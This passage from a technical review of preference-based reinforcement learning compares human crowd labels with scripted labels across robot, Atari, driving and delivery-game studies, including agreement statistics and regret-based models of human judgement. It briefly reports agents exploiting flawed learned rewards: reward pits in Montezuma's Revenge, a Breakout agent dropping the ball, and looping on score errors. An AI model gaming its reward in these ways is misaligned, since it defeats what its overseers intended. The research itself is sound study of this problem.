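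Metcalf and colleagues attribute the lead to ties. In the first round, the crowd rated some pairs equal, but the program never did. The robot was mostly flailing at that stage, and one clip might have a slightly higher return for reasons unrelated to standing or walking. The program still labels that clip as better, and the reward model then has to fit the label using some feature of the clip.

This explanation is plausible and fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a simulated labeller that could declare ties did better than the error-free one on a four-legged walking task. But Metcalf and colleagues did not test it. They could have given the program a tie threshold, relabelled the same pairs, and checked whether the human labellers' lead disappeared.

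The crowd and the program also disagreed on many pairs where the crowd expressed a preference. In the first round, their labels matched on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. The program never declared a tie, so every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, which overstates the disagreement. If a quarter of the crowd's labels for running had been ties, for instance, the two would have agreed on 77 per cent of the remaining pairs.

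Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels can disagree a good deal and still train similar agents, because running had the lowest match and the smallest difference in returns. The running result alone is weak evidence, since no agent could learn much about running in so few steps. Standing provides better support, because it had the lowest match of the three tasks after the first round, yet the average returns up to step 190,000 were 0.59 and 0.60. The Enduro result also supports this conclusion, since a reward model can miss many fine distinctions and still lead to good play.

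### Agreement among the raters

With 50 answers for every pair, Metcalf and colleagues could also measure how far the raters agreed with one another. They used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If two raters choose between two answers and each uses both equally often, they would agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.1 would then mean that they agree on 55 per cent of pairs, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean 72.5 per cent.

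Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The raters could hardly agree on which flailing robot walked better, but they agreed moderately well once the clips showed recognisable attempts. Ties became slightly less common overall, declining steadily for standing. For walking and running, they declined at first, rose around the middle of the labelling period, and then declined until the last round.

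It might seem sensible to train the reward model only on pairs that the raters agreed about. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the labels from the first round, comparing the 100 pairs with the highest agreement and the 100 with the lowest with 100 pairs chosen at random. The table gives the normalised returns:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
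| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pairs with low agreement made worse training data. Selecting for high agreement also did harm in standing and walking, and in running the improvement was within the normal variation between runs. This may be because raters agree most when one clip is obviously better. A reward model trained only on obvious pairs has no close ones to learn from, and it gets little information about which clips are about equally good. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest agreement groups shared 27 of them, and the table probably understates the effect of agreement.

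Metcalf and colleagues infer from the agents' later scores that labelling became harder for people as the agents improved, and from the raters' growing agreement that it became easier. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, but the scores and the agreement are compatible if people found it easier to decide which clip was better but their choices did not follow the target reward.

The results for standing fit this reading best. By the eighth round, raters agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than they did for walking or running. Yet their labels matched the program's least on standing, and their agents later fell furthest behind on that task. Random mistakes would have lowered the raters' agreement with one another as well as with the program. This suggests that the raters shared a view of good standing that differed from the target reward, although they may all have missed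 something that is hard to see in a video.

### A yardstick that favours the program

Scoring agents on the target reward puts human labels at a disadvantage if people want something different from that reward. Suppose one agent in Montezuma's Revenge collects 3,000 points and dies ten times, while another collects 2,500 points and dies once. The first agent has the higher game score, but an annotator who cares about deaths may prefer the second. If agents were scored by points, the human labels would appear to have worked less well, even if they had produced exactly the agent the annotator wanted.

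The program's labels can't have this problem, because the same function produces the labels and the grades. People can score higher than the program only if their labels lead the agent to a high target reward more effectively than the reward itself does, as apparently happened in Ant, Enduro and Beamrider. Their leads in those tasks are therefore more notable, and some of their shortfalls are probably smaller than they look.

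However, how performance was measured does not explain every failure. The reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge would be a failure by any measure, because nobody wanted an agent that wandered fruitlessly. The same is probably true of the Q\*bert agent that could not finish the first level.

The target reward may also be a poor description of the task. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the walking behaviour learned from human labels was a run, because both of the robot's feet were off the ground at the same time. The reward did not require what most people would call walking, and the human-trained agents had an average normalised return of 0.80 late in training. The raters' instructions gave them no reason to object to running either. These were Christiano and colleagues' instructions for walking, which used the same two criteria as those for the hopping robot: movement to the right and height.

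Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured how far a handwritten reward can differ from the judgement of the person who wrote it. They trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops, once with 1,000 synthetic labels and once with 1,000 human ones. Their reward favoured movement along a circle and penalised drifting out of the circle's plane and jerky control commands. The human annotator, who had designed this reward, watched 1,064 pairs of clips and could not judge 64 of them. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

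The annotator called 76 pairs equal and expressed a preference on 924. Those preferences matched the reward's ranking 561 times, or 60.7 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the reward were treated as correct, the annotator would be wrong on 39 per cent of these pairs. Students disagreed with an expert-written backflip reward at about the same rate in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The agent trained on the annotator's labels still learned to fly the loops in simulation and on a real drone, as did the agent trained on synthetic labels.

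Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the limits of handwritten rewards, since the annotator knew the task well. An observer judges smoothness, timing and the overall impression of a manoeuvre, which are hard to express as a score for each moment. This is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. The researchers acknowledge that a viewer can see the drone's path but not its rotation rates or energy use, and that the camera angle affects the judgement. The annotator may also have been inconsistent on close pairs. Showing some pairs twice would have shown how consistent the annotator was.

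The study also avoided part of the yardstick problem. An agent's quality goes up and down during training, so researchers have to choose which version to keep. For the agents trained on synthetic labels, Merk and colleagues kept the version with the highest target reward. The annotator chose the version for the agent trained on human labels, so the annotator's standard applied to both that agent's labels and the final choice. Because the researchers and the annotator used different standards, the study shows that both methods can work but not which one works better.

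*Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 paper on robot learning, reports an experiment in which five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. The researchers displayed each segment's return above the clip, but described it as only a soft reference because people do not judge by return alone. The display probably made the volunteers' labels more like the idealised labeller's. This makes the target reward a fairer way to score the agent, but the experiment then reveals less about what people would choose on their own. Researchers also could not display the return in a task without a known reward.

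Without such a display, researchers often judge the agents by eye. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting goals, used labels from two of its authors on a simulated running robot. One wanted it to run fast, and the other wanted it to move calmly with little effort. Each labelled 200 pairs in less than half an hour, without seeing the target rewards. The first teacher's agent took long, bounding strides, while the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. These differences are easy to see without a score, but the teachers knew the method and the task, and the paper presents the result only to show that the method can work with people.

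A more neutral test would ask new raters to compare the finished agents without telling them which labels each had learned from. If they preferred the human-trained agent on the standing task, its low normalised return would reflect a poor match between the target reward and what people want. If they preferred the other agent, the human labels would have produced a worse agent. The raters would still miss qualities that don't show on video, such as a drone's energy use, so researchers would need to measure those separately.

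## Fixed datasets labelled twice: whether the better method stays better

In live training, earlier labels affect which clips a labeller sees next, so a gap between the final agents could come from the labels themselves or from the behaviour that earlier labels led to.

Researchers can avoid this problem by working from recordings:

1. They take a fixed set of recordings of other agents and hide the rewards.
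2. People compare pairs of segments from these recordings, and so does a program that reads the target reward.
3. The researchers fit one reward model to each set of labels and use it to score every step in the recordings.
4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recordings without acting, trains one agent on each set of scores.
5. The researchers let both agents act and grade them on the same measure.

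Because the agents never add to the recordings, researchers can train many methods on the same crowd's labels. They can therefore check whether the method that does best with the program's labels also does best with people's labels, which the live experiments did not test.

Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which leaves it less room to exploit a flawed reward. This design is therefore less likely to reveal failures like the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge.

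### How the crowd's labels were made

The main source of such paired labels is *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). About 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning compared clips from some 30 tasks, with 2,000 comparisons for nearly every task. The clips of walking robots last four seconds each.

The researchers gave crowd workers five labelled examples with explanations, checked their answers against a small set of expert labels, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. The crowd's labels are therefore probably closer to the researchers' own judgement than an unfiltered crowd's would be.

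That judgement still differs from the target reward. Workers had to mark down a two-legged robot that slipped or walked on one leg, even if it travelled farther than the other robot. A program that adds up rewards for speed could choose the robot that travelled farther.

### Whether scores fall

Only the order of the methods matters for choosing between them. Human labels may change that order even when the average score hardly moves, and they may also lower the scores without affecting the order.

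Yuan and colleagues report scores for the walking robots on a scale where 0 is an agent that acts at random and 100 is an expert. They tested six combinations of methods on nine sets of recordings. The overall average was 64.3 with scripted labels and 62.0 with crowd labels, so scores were only slightly lower with human labels.

In three driving tasks, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those trained on scripted labels. This comparison is less biased towards scripted labels than most, because those labels came from a handwritten reward with eight parts, while the researchers graded agents on success. However, the crowd workers' instructions put reaching the goal and avoiding collisions first, so their labels were close to the success measure.

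Agents also scored higher with crowd labels than with scripted ones in all five Atari games, although the lead was tiny in three. The largest relative gap was in Breakout, where the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, trained with human labels, had learned to drop the ball and restart. An agent that stays close to recorded play is less likely to learn this, and Yuan and colleagues had also told workers to prefer the clip that scored more.

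More recent evidence comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its method, VOTP, starts from only ten labelled pairs. It uses a pretrained video model to find which labelled clips an unlabelled pair resembles, and gives the pair the preference those clips suggest. This turns ten labels into thousands, so one wrong label could produce many others.

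The table compares ten scripted labels with human ones. The first column gives the result of the same offline algorithm when every reward is zero. The last four rows before the average are robot-arm tasks, which are scored by success rate instead of on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Recordings | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
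| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

"Medium-expert" recordings mix the behaviour of a partly trained agent with that of an expert, and "medium-replay" recordings cover everything an agent did while training to a medium level. Luu and colleagues mention six datasets, but their table has these seven. The table also gives the plate and puck tasks the same scripted score and spread. Their main results have the same score for the puck task but a different spread, so only the spread appears to be a copying error.

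The average score is 3.1 points lower with human labels than with scripted ones. The two Walker2d datasets account for the whole drop, and the other five together gain slightly. On Walker2d medium-expert, the agent did worse with human labels than with no reward information, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Half of the recordings in that dataset come from an expert, so an algorithm that stays close to the recordings already scores about 100, and a high score on such data is weak evidence that the labels were good. Across all seven datasets, scripted labels added 24.4 points to the zero-reward average and human labels added 21.3, or 87 per cent as much.

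An eighth dataset, Hopper medium-replay, is missing from the comparison. Luu and colleagues used human labels for it even in their main experiments, because scripted labels, even in large numbers, had been ineffective with every method. Yuan and colleagues' results are similar for one common combination of methods, which scored 70.1 on this dataset with scripted labels and 87.1 with crowd labels. One possible reason is that these recordings include a lot of early, clumsy behaviour. A robot that lunges forward just before it falls can earn a high return in a short clip, whereas the crowd workers were told to count an imminent fall against it.

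Luu and colleagues tested only their own method with both kinds of labels, so their table does not show whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Whether the order changes

The six combinations in *Uni-RLHF* pair three offline algorithms with two reward models. TD3BC keeps the agent's actions close to the recorded ones, CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that aren't in the recordings, and IQL avoids estimating the value of such actions. The simple reward model scores each step on its own, while the transformer also uses the preceding steps and can give some steps more weight than others.

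This table gives the average over the nine walking-robot datasets, recalculated from the individual scores, with the rank in brackets:

| Combination | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple | 74.9 (1) | 51.9 (5) |
| IQL, simple | 73.8 (2) | 73.3 (1) |
| IQL, transformer | 70.5 (3) | 69.1 (3) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4) | 71.8 (2) |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5) | 55.7 (4) |
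| CQL, simple | 50.9 (6) | 50.1 (6) |

TD3BC with the simple reward model scored highest with scripted labels. With the crowd's labels, it scored 21 points less than the best combination, even though the overall average barely changed.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

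ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

The rank differences in the table are 4, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 22. With six combinations (n = 6), ρ = 1 − 132/210, or 0.37.

The same calculation gives 0.89 for six maze datasets and 0.94 for nine datasets with a robot hand. Both figures are high mostly because the offline algorithms differ greatly in performance. TD3BC, for instance, scored zero in the largest mazes even with the true reward, so neither kind of label is needed to rule it out there.

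Comparing the two reward models under the same offline algorithm is more informative, because the reward model is the part that learns from the labels. There are nine such comparisons, one for each algorithm in each group of tasks. The transformer won four of them with scripted labels and eight with crowd labels, although some margins were very small. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer's selection of key events is closer to human judgement. If so, tests with the idealised labeller will tend to undervalue it.

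### Twelve combinations under both kinds of label

In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained new diffusion-based reward models on the same two sets of labels. In diffusion, a network learns to remove noise from data, and it makes smaller errors on data like those it was trained on. Their network learns to make small errors on steps from preferred segments and large errors on steps from rejected ones, and the size of the error determines the reward. A second version, called conditional, processes each step twice, once as if it came from a preferred segment and once as if from a rejected one, and compares the two errors.

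Pang and colleagues also reran the two older reward models, which makes twelve combinations. Some of their printed averages do not match the individual scores, so this table again uses averages recalculated from the nine walking-robot datasets:

| Combination | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, conditional diffusion | 79.2 (1) | 77.6 (5) | 4 |
| IQL, diffusion | 79.0 (2) | 78.7 (4) | 2 |
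| CQL, diffusion | 78.6 (3) | 75.5 (7) | 4 |
| TD3BC, diffusion | 78.3 (4) | 79.5 (2) | 2 |
| IQL, conditional diffusion | 74.3 (5) | 79.3 (3) | 2 |
| TD3BC, conditional diffusion | 73.6 (6) | 81.2 (1) | 5 |
| IQL, simple | 73.3 (7) | 72.4 (8) | 1 |
| TD3BC, simple | 72.6 (8) | 45.9 (12) | 4 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.6 (9) | 53.8 (10) | 1 |
| IQL, transformer | 61.9 (10) | 75.7 (6) | 4 |
| CQL, transformer | 59.7 (11) | 57.0 (9) | 2 |
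| CQL, simple | 55.3 (12) | 52.4 (11) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 108, so ρ = 1 − 648/1,716, or 0.62. The printed averages give 0.69. One scripted score for the first combination also looks like a copying error, but using that combination's printed average instead raises ρ only to 0.64.

Nearly all of the agreement behind the correlation of 0.62 comes from the large gap between diffusion models and older ones. With every offline algorithm, both diffusion models beat both older models, whichever labels they used. Within the six diffusion combinations, the correlation is −0.77, and within the six older ones it is 0.09. Scripted labels alone would have supported Pang and colleagues' main claim that diffusion rewards are better, but would not have identified the best diffusion method.

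The negative figure should not be taken too literally, since the six diffusion averages lie within 6 points of one another under either set of labels. Choosing the combination that scored highest with scripted labels would also have lost only 3.6 points with the crowd's labels, where it scored 77.6 and the best combination scored 81.2.

### Chance or labels

Offline training results vary a good deal between runs, so some methods would change rank even if the labels stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues trained each combination three times, and Pang and colleagues used five runs. Using identical crowd labels, Yuan and colleagues report 22.7 for IQL with the transformer on Hopper medium-replay, while Pang and colleagues report 88.8.

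The two papers have six combinations in common, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the reordering is due to chance:

| What differs between the two rankings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Label source, in Yuan and colleagues' runs | 0.37 |
| Label source, in Pang and colleagues' runs | 0.09 |
| Research team, both using scripted labels | 0.89 |
| Research team, both using crowd labels | 0.66 |

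Changing the labels altered the order more than repeating the experiment did. With only six combinations, correlations of this size are uncertain. Both teams also used labels from the same crowd, and a different crowd might have produced yet another order.

The drop in TD3BC's performance with the simple reward model is the firmest result, because it appears in both papers. When crowd labels replaced scripted ones, TD3BC lost 23 points in one paper and 27 in the other. On Walker2d medium-expert, it scored about 110 with scripted labels in both papers, with almost no variation between runs. With crowd labels, its average was 74.5 in one and 70.8 in the other, with standard deviations of 59 and 46, which suggests that some runs collapsed completely, a failure that the results with scripted labels did not reveal. With either diffusion reward, TD3BC again scored about 110 on crowd labels, so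 the problem lies in how it combines with the simple reward model.

The transformer's advantage with crowd labels also reappears in Pang and colleagues' runs on the walking robots. The transformer beat the simple model with all three algorithms when the labels came from the crowd, but with only one when they were scripted.

When choosing between methods, these results support trusting the idealised labeller to identify large improvements that hold across several algorithms, but a lead of a few points may disappear with human labels. Even a top rank can be misleading if the method depends on error-free labels.

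### Rules for choosing which pairs to label

Researchers can also use a fixed dataset to test rules for choosing pairs, by revealing each label only when the rule selects its pair. Zhou and Biyik choose the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the reward model. They calculate how uncertain the answer is overall, then subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the correct reward model were known.

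Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one gives segment A a 90 per cent chance of being preferred while the other gives it 10 per cent. Averaged over the two models, A has a 50 per cent chance, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Under either model alone it is 0.47 bits, so the answer should provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both models gave A a 50 per cent chance, the answer would provide no information, and the rule would avoid the pair.

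This reasoning assumes that all the answers come from one set of preferences. In a crowd, the answer to the first pair may depend on which worker receives it, in which case it doesn't show which model is right. This fits Zhou and Biyik's poor results with crowd labels.

Choosing which pairs to label can nevertheless improve results with real people. Yuan and colleagues bought 100 new crowd labels for each of three selection rules on Hopper medium-replay and trained IQL with the simple reward model. Random choice scored 42.8. Choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most scored 63.3, and choosing those with the most uncertain predicted answer scored 44.5. They also report a test in a maze, but it is unreliable because two of its three scores match results from their main experiments down to the standard deviation, and one of those results is for a different algorithm. They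 did not repeat the Hopper test with scripted labels, so it is unclear whether the same rule would have done best with an idealised labeller.

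## Studies of what people respond to when they compare

In the robot and drone experiments described earlier, human labels did not match the target reward on a quarter to two-fifths of the pairs. People may have tried to judge the return and got it wrong, or they may have judged something else. A researcher can imitate mistakes by adding errors to the idealised labeller, but imitating a different criterion would require a program that computes something other than the return.

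To tell these explanations apart, researchers need raters who know the target reward, and pairs on which different criteria give different answers.

### Return against regret in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues set up such a test in their 2022 paper. Participants compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid of ten by ten cells, with these rewards:

- Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the episode.
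- Hitting a sheep costs 50 points and also ends the episode.
- Any other move costs 1 point on plain road and 2 points on brick.
- A coin in the cell adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay where they are, so a plain cell with a coin is free to enter.

The researchers presented the points as dollars and told participants that the van should make as much money as possible. Participants drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then played two episodes on the map used for the comparisons. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded all "can't tell" answers and dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

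The competing criterion was regret, which measures how far the van's moves fell short of the best available ones. Because nothing in this game is random, a segment's regret is the best final total possible at its start minus the best final total still possible at its end. Suppose the van starts four cells from the destination. In segment A it drives three cells towards the destination over plain road, and in segment B it drives three cells away over coins. The returns are −3 for A and 0 for B, so the idealised labeller prefers B. After A, however, the van is one move from the 50 points and can finish with 47, the best total possible at the start. After B it has to come back and can finish with only 46. A's regret is therefore 0 and B's is 1.

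Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash turns away and only scrapes the wall. If a scrape has a reward of −1, the first clip has a return of 0 and the second a return of −1, so the idealised labeller prefers the first. If a crash has a reward of −100, and the first car could have avoided it at the start of the clip but not by the end, the first clip has a regret of 100. The second has a regret of 0 if a scrape was the best outcome available. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

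Regret also predicted the participants' choices in the delivery game better than return did. The researchers put each criterion into the Bradley-Terry formula and measured the cross-entropy loss on labels they had held back. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the participants' actual answers. Neither criterion was a good predictor, but part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since no model can get below 0.69 on a pair that a participant called "same".

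A second test gives clearer evidence that people were judging something other than the return. Knox and colleagues took pairs whose returns differed by the same amount and checked whether choices also depended on how the van's prospects changed over each segment. If people were judging only the return and making random mistakes, the change in prospects should make no difference. In both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

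The researchers also fitted reward functions to the human labels, once assuming that people compare by return and once assuming that they compare by regret, and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 labels or more, both assumptions always produced near-optimal driving, though regret nearly always did slightly better. With 18 to 91 labels, regret produced near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help the return-based learner, so the choice of pairs did not favour regret. Without that batch, the return-based learner did worse than driving at random.

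The policies are weaker evidence about people than the choices are. Regret-based learning also did better in simulations on 100 random maps, where each learner received labels generated by its own criterion, so its success with human labels may come partly from the method itself. The game also suited regret in one respect, because participants had practised it and knew where the van should go. Still, Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to find from most cells, so participants could not see the regret directly.

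### What a return-based learner makes of regret

If people judge by regret, a return-based method learns something close to negative regret and uses it in place of the true reward. This does no harm if the scores are exact, and Knox and colleagues (2023) explain why the substitute can even be easier to learn from than the true reward.

The best possible future total is 0 from every situation, so an agent can judge an action by its own score without looking ahead, and the discount factor no longer matters. In the delivery game, the true reward gives 50 points at the end of a long drive, while the mistaken one penalises every wrong turn immediately.

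If the scores contain errors, an agent that maximises their sum can get stuck in a loop. Suppose C and D are neighbouring coin cells, entering either gives a reward of 0, and C is next to the destination. Moves between C and D then have a regret of 0, as does the final move from C to the destination. Now suppose the learner gives the final move a score of 0.03 and each move between C and D a score of 0.02. An agent that maximises its total score can earn 0.04 on every round trip, so it keeps looping and never delivers anything. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each cell drives from C to the destination.

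Knox and colleagues recommend this second way of using the scores, which also avoids the reinforcement learning stage. They show that the two uses can lead to different behaviour only if the best action's score differs from 0 in at least one situation.

The same algorithm may learn a reward from the idealised labeller and something closer to negative regret from people, yet produce good behaviour in both cases. This could help explain why human and synthetic labels often disagree but train similar agents.

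### Raters who can see the return

Even a rater who knows all the rules may add up the points wrongly. The five volunteers in the residual-reward study didn't have to add anything, because each segment's return was shown on the screen, yet most of them sometimes preferred the segment with the lower return. They could hardly have misjudged the returns, but five people are too few to show how often people in general would choose a segment they know has the lower return.

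Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a display in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the delivery game and randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 39 saw each segment's return and the rewards that made it up. Another group of 43 saw the regret and the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the two paths. The researchers asked all three groups which segment showed better behaviour, and did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

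The group that saw the return came closest to having the idealised labeller's knowledge. Its labels agreed with those of an error-free labeller judging by return 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent in the control group. The idealised labeller scores 100 per cent by construction, so showing the return closed about half of the gap and left a quarter of the answers different. Showing the regret raised agreement with an error-free labeller judging by regret from 55.9 to 75.8 per cent. Participants could also answer "same", so guessing would not produce exactly 50 per cent.

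The gain of 27 points may overstate the effect, because the groups judged different pairs. Pairs in which one segment ended early, for example at the destination, made up 46 per cent of the labels from people who saw the return but only 21 per cent of the control group's. If the agreement figures cover all the labels, and people agree with the return on every pair of this kind, this difference could account for up to 17 of the 27 points. The true figure is probably smaller, but the study does not report it.

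Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that each group's labels fitted its own criterion better than any other group's labels did, which suggests that displaying the numbers changed how people judged. If the display had only taught participants more about the rewards in general, one group's labels should have fitted both criteria best.

The reason a quarter of the answers still differed is less clear. Comparing two displayed numbers is easy, so mistakes are unlikely to explain many of these cases. Some participants may have ignored the numbers. Others may have reasonably taken "better behaviour" to mean more than a higher score.

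### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two interventions that don't require displaying the return: training people to use a criterion, and changing the question.

In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the return, or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks segments by regret when both start from the same cell. Training then continued in four steps:

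1. Participants labelled six practice pairs without guidance on how to choose.
2. The researchers told them to use the criterion and went through a detailed example.
3. Participants labelled six more pairs and received feedback on each answer.
4. They read how not to choose, then labelled another six pairs with feedback. The return group, for instance, learned to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later.

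Each participant then judged 50 pairs with no scores on the screen. A follow-up experiment used the same training but took the 50 pairs from a new spaceship game with different rewards. In the rewording experiments, participants received no training in a criterion, and only the question changed.

The table gives the percentage of labels that match those of an error-free labeller who uses the target criterion:

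| Intervention | Target criterion | People per group | Control | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Return | 10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| | Regret | 10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, new game | Return | 10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| | Regret | 10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| New question | Return | 9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| | Regret | 9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

The control columns support the 2022 result. Without any intervention, people's preferences agreed more with regret than with return in all three experiments, as they had in the experiment with displayed numbers.

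Training people to use the return raised agreement by 22 points in the original game. All the groups judged the same 500 pairs, so the choice of pairs cannot explain this gain. Agreement was almost the same as when the return was displayed, but probably for a different reason. People who saw the return knew which path had the higher one but were not told to choose it. The trained group was asked which path had the highest score so far but had to work out the scores themselves, so arithmetic mistakes are a more likely cause of their remaining disagreement. The researchers did not test a group with both the numbers and the instruction, which would have been the closest human equivalent of the idealised labeller.

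The participants' opinions of the rules they had learned also suggest that people have a criterion of their own. When asked how often they agreed with the rule about which path was better, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), people trained on return averaged 4.2 and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. People could follow the idealised labeller's rule reasonably well but often disagreed with it about which path was better.

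Regret was harder to use than return, however. In the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret had more trouble concentrating than those trained on return, and rated their ability to work out the required quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired them out. Training on regret also had less room to increase agreement, since untrained people's choices already matched regret on 73 per cent of pairs. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which untrained raters already seem to do.

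All these figures come from people who understood the task. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 19 of 49 participants for failing the comprehension or attention checks: nine of 19 in both the control and return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Such uneven losses weaken the random assignment, because the people who remained in one group may have been more careful than those in another. In the first rewording experiment, 33 of 60 failed. An unfiltered crowd would probably make simple mistakes more often than these results suggest.

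Changing the question took almost no effort but had a smaller effect than training. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes raised agreement with return by 10 points, about half as much as training did. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change agreement with regret, perhaps because people already understood the control question that way.

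A final experiment added chance to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, so a good decision can end badly. This separates regret, which excludes luck, from a criterion called change in expected return, which includes luck in what the van earned and where it ended up. The untrained group agreed with change in expected return on 67.8 per cent of pairs and with regret on 65.9 per cent. With ten people per group, this difference is too small to settle whether raters ignore luck. Rewording the question did not significantly raise agreement with either criterion. The question intended to favour change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made the labels fit regret better under the probabilistic version of the model.

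### When better agreement produced worse agents

Researchers usually try to make people answer more like the assumed labeller in order to train better agents. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the return or the regret, the learner that assumed people compare by that quantity produced near-optimal driving more often than it did with the control group's labels. The exception was the return-based learner on the largest training sets, where it did equally well with both sets of labels.

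In the training experiment in the original game, however, a return-based learner often failed to find near-optimal driving from the labels of people trained to judge by return, even though those labels matched the idealised labeller's much more often. The researchers attribute this to the shift problem, which only pairs of unequal length can resolve. Only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended early, and too few of those reached the destination. Adding 50 synthetic labels for pairs in which one van arrived early improved the results for every group, which supports this explanation.

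The same return-based learner did well with labels from people trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that it was learning negative regret and using it as a reward, as Knox and colleagues had described in 2023. If so, teaching people to imitate the idealised labeller removed information that the algorithm had been using even though it was not designed to.

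In the spaceship experiment, training people on regret did not change how well their labels agreed with it, yet those labels produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's. These comparisons rest on about ten people per group, and the researchers judged them from graphs without a statistical test. Even so, they are reason enough not to treat agreement with a labelling rule as a measure of how useful the labels are.

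### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Judging by regret means assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, but real agents often don't. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people also consider how capable they think the agent is.

In the main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road far from the edge. The short road saves 10 points, and a fall costs 100. On average, taking the short road gains 8 points for a car that falls 2 per cent of the time and loses 10 for one that falls 20 per cent of the time. If both recordings show a safe drive, the idealised labeller prefers the short road because it sees no fall. A labeller who judges by regret may also prefer it, on the assumption that the car can drive it perfectly. A person who doubts the car's steering would choose the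 long road, and if those doubts are justified, this label will train a safer agent.

To describe such judgements, Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret-based model but replace the optimal agent with the one the rater imagines. They define the ideal belief for a rater as the one whose labels would train an agent as good as any labelling of the given pairs could produce. Raters should assume an optimal agent if they can give unlimited error-free labels and the agent can learn any behaviour, but a lower expectation may be better if labels are few or noisy or the agent is limited. Finding the ideal belief may require perfect knowledge of the environment or the training algorithm, so it is more a standard for judging beliefs than a practical instruction.

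They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. Let J\* be the expected return of the agent trained under the ideal belief and J the expected return of the agent trained under the rater's belief. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, and γ is the discount factor, then

J ≥ J\* − δ / (1 − γ)

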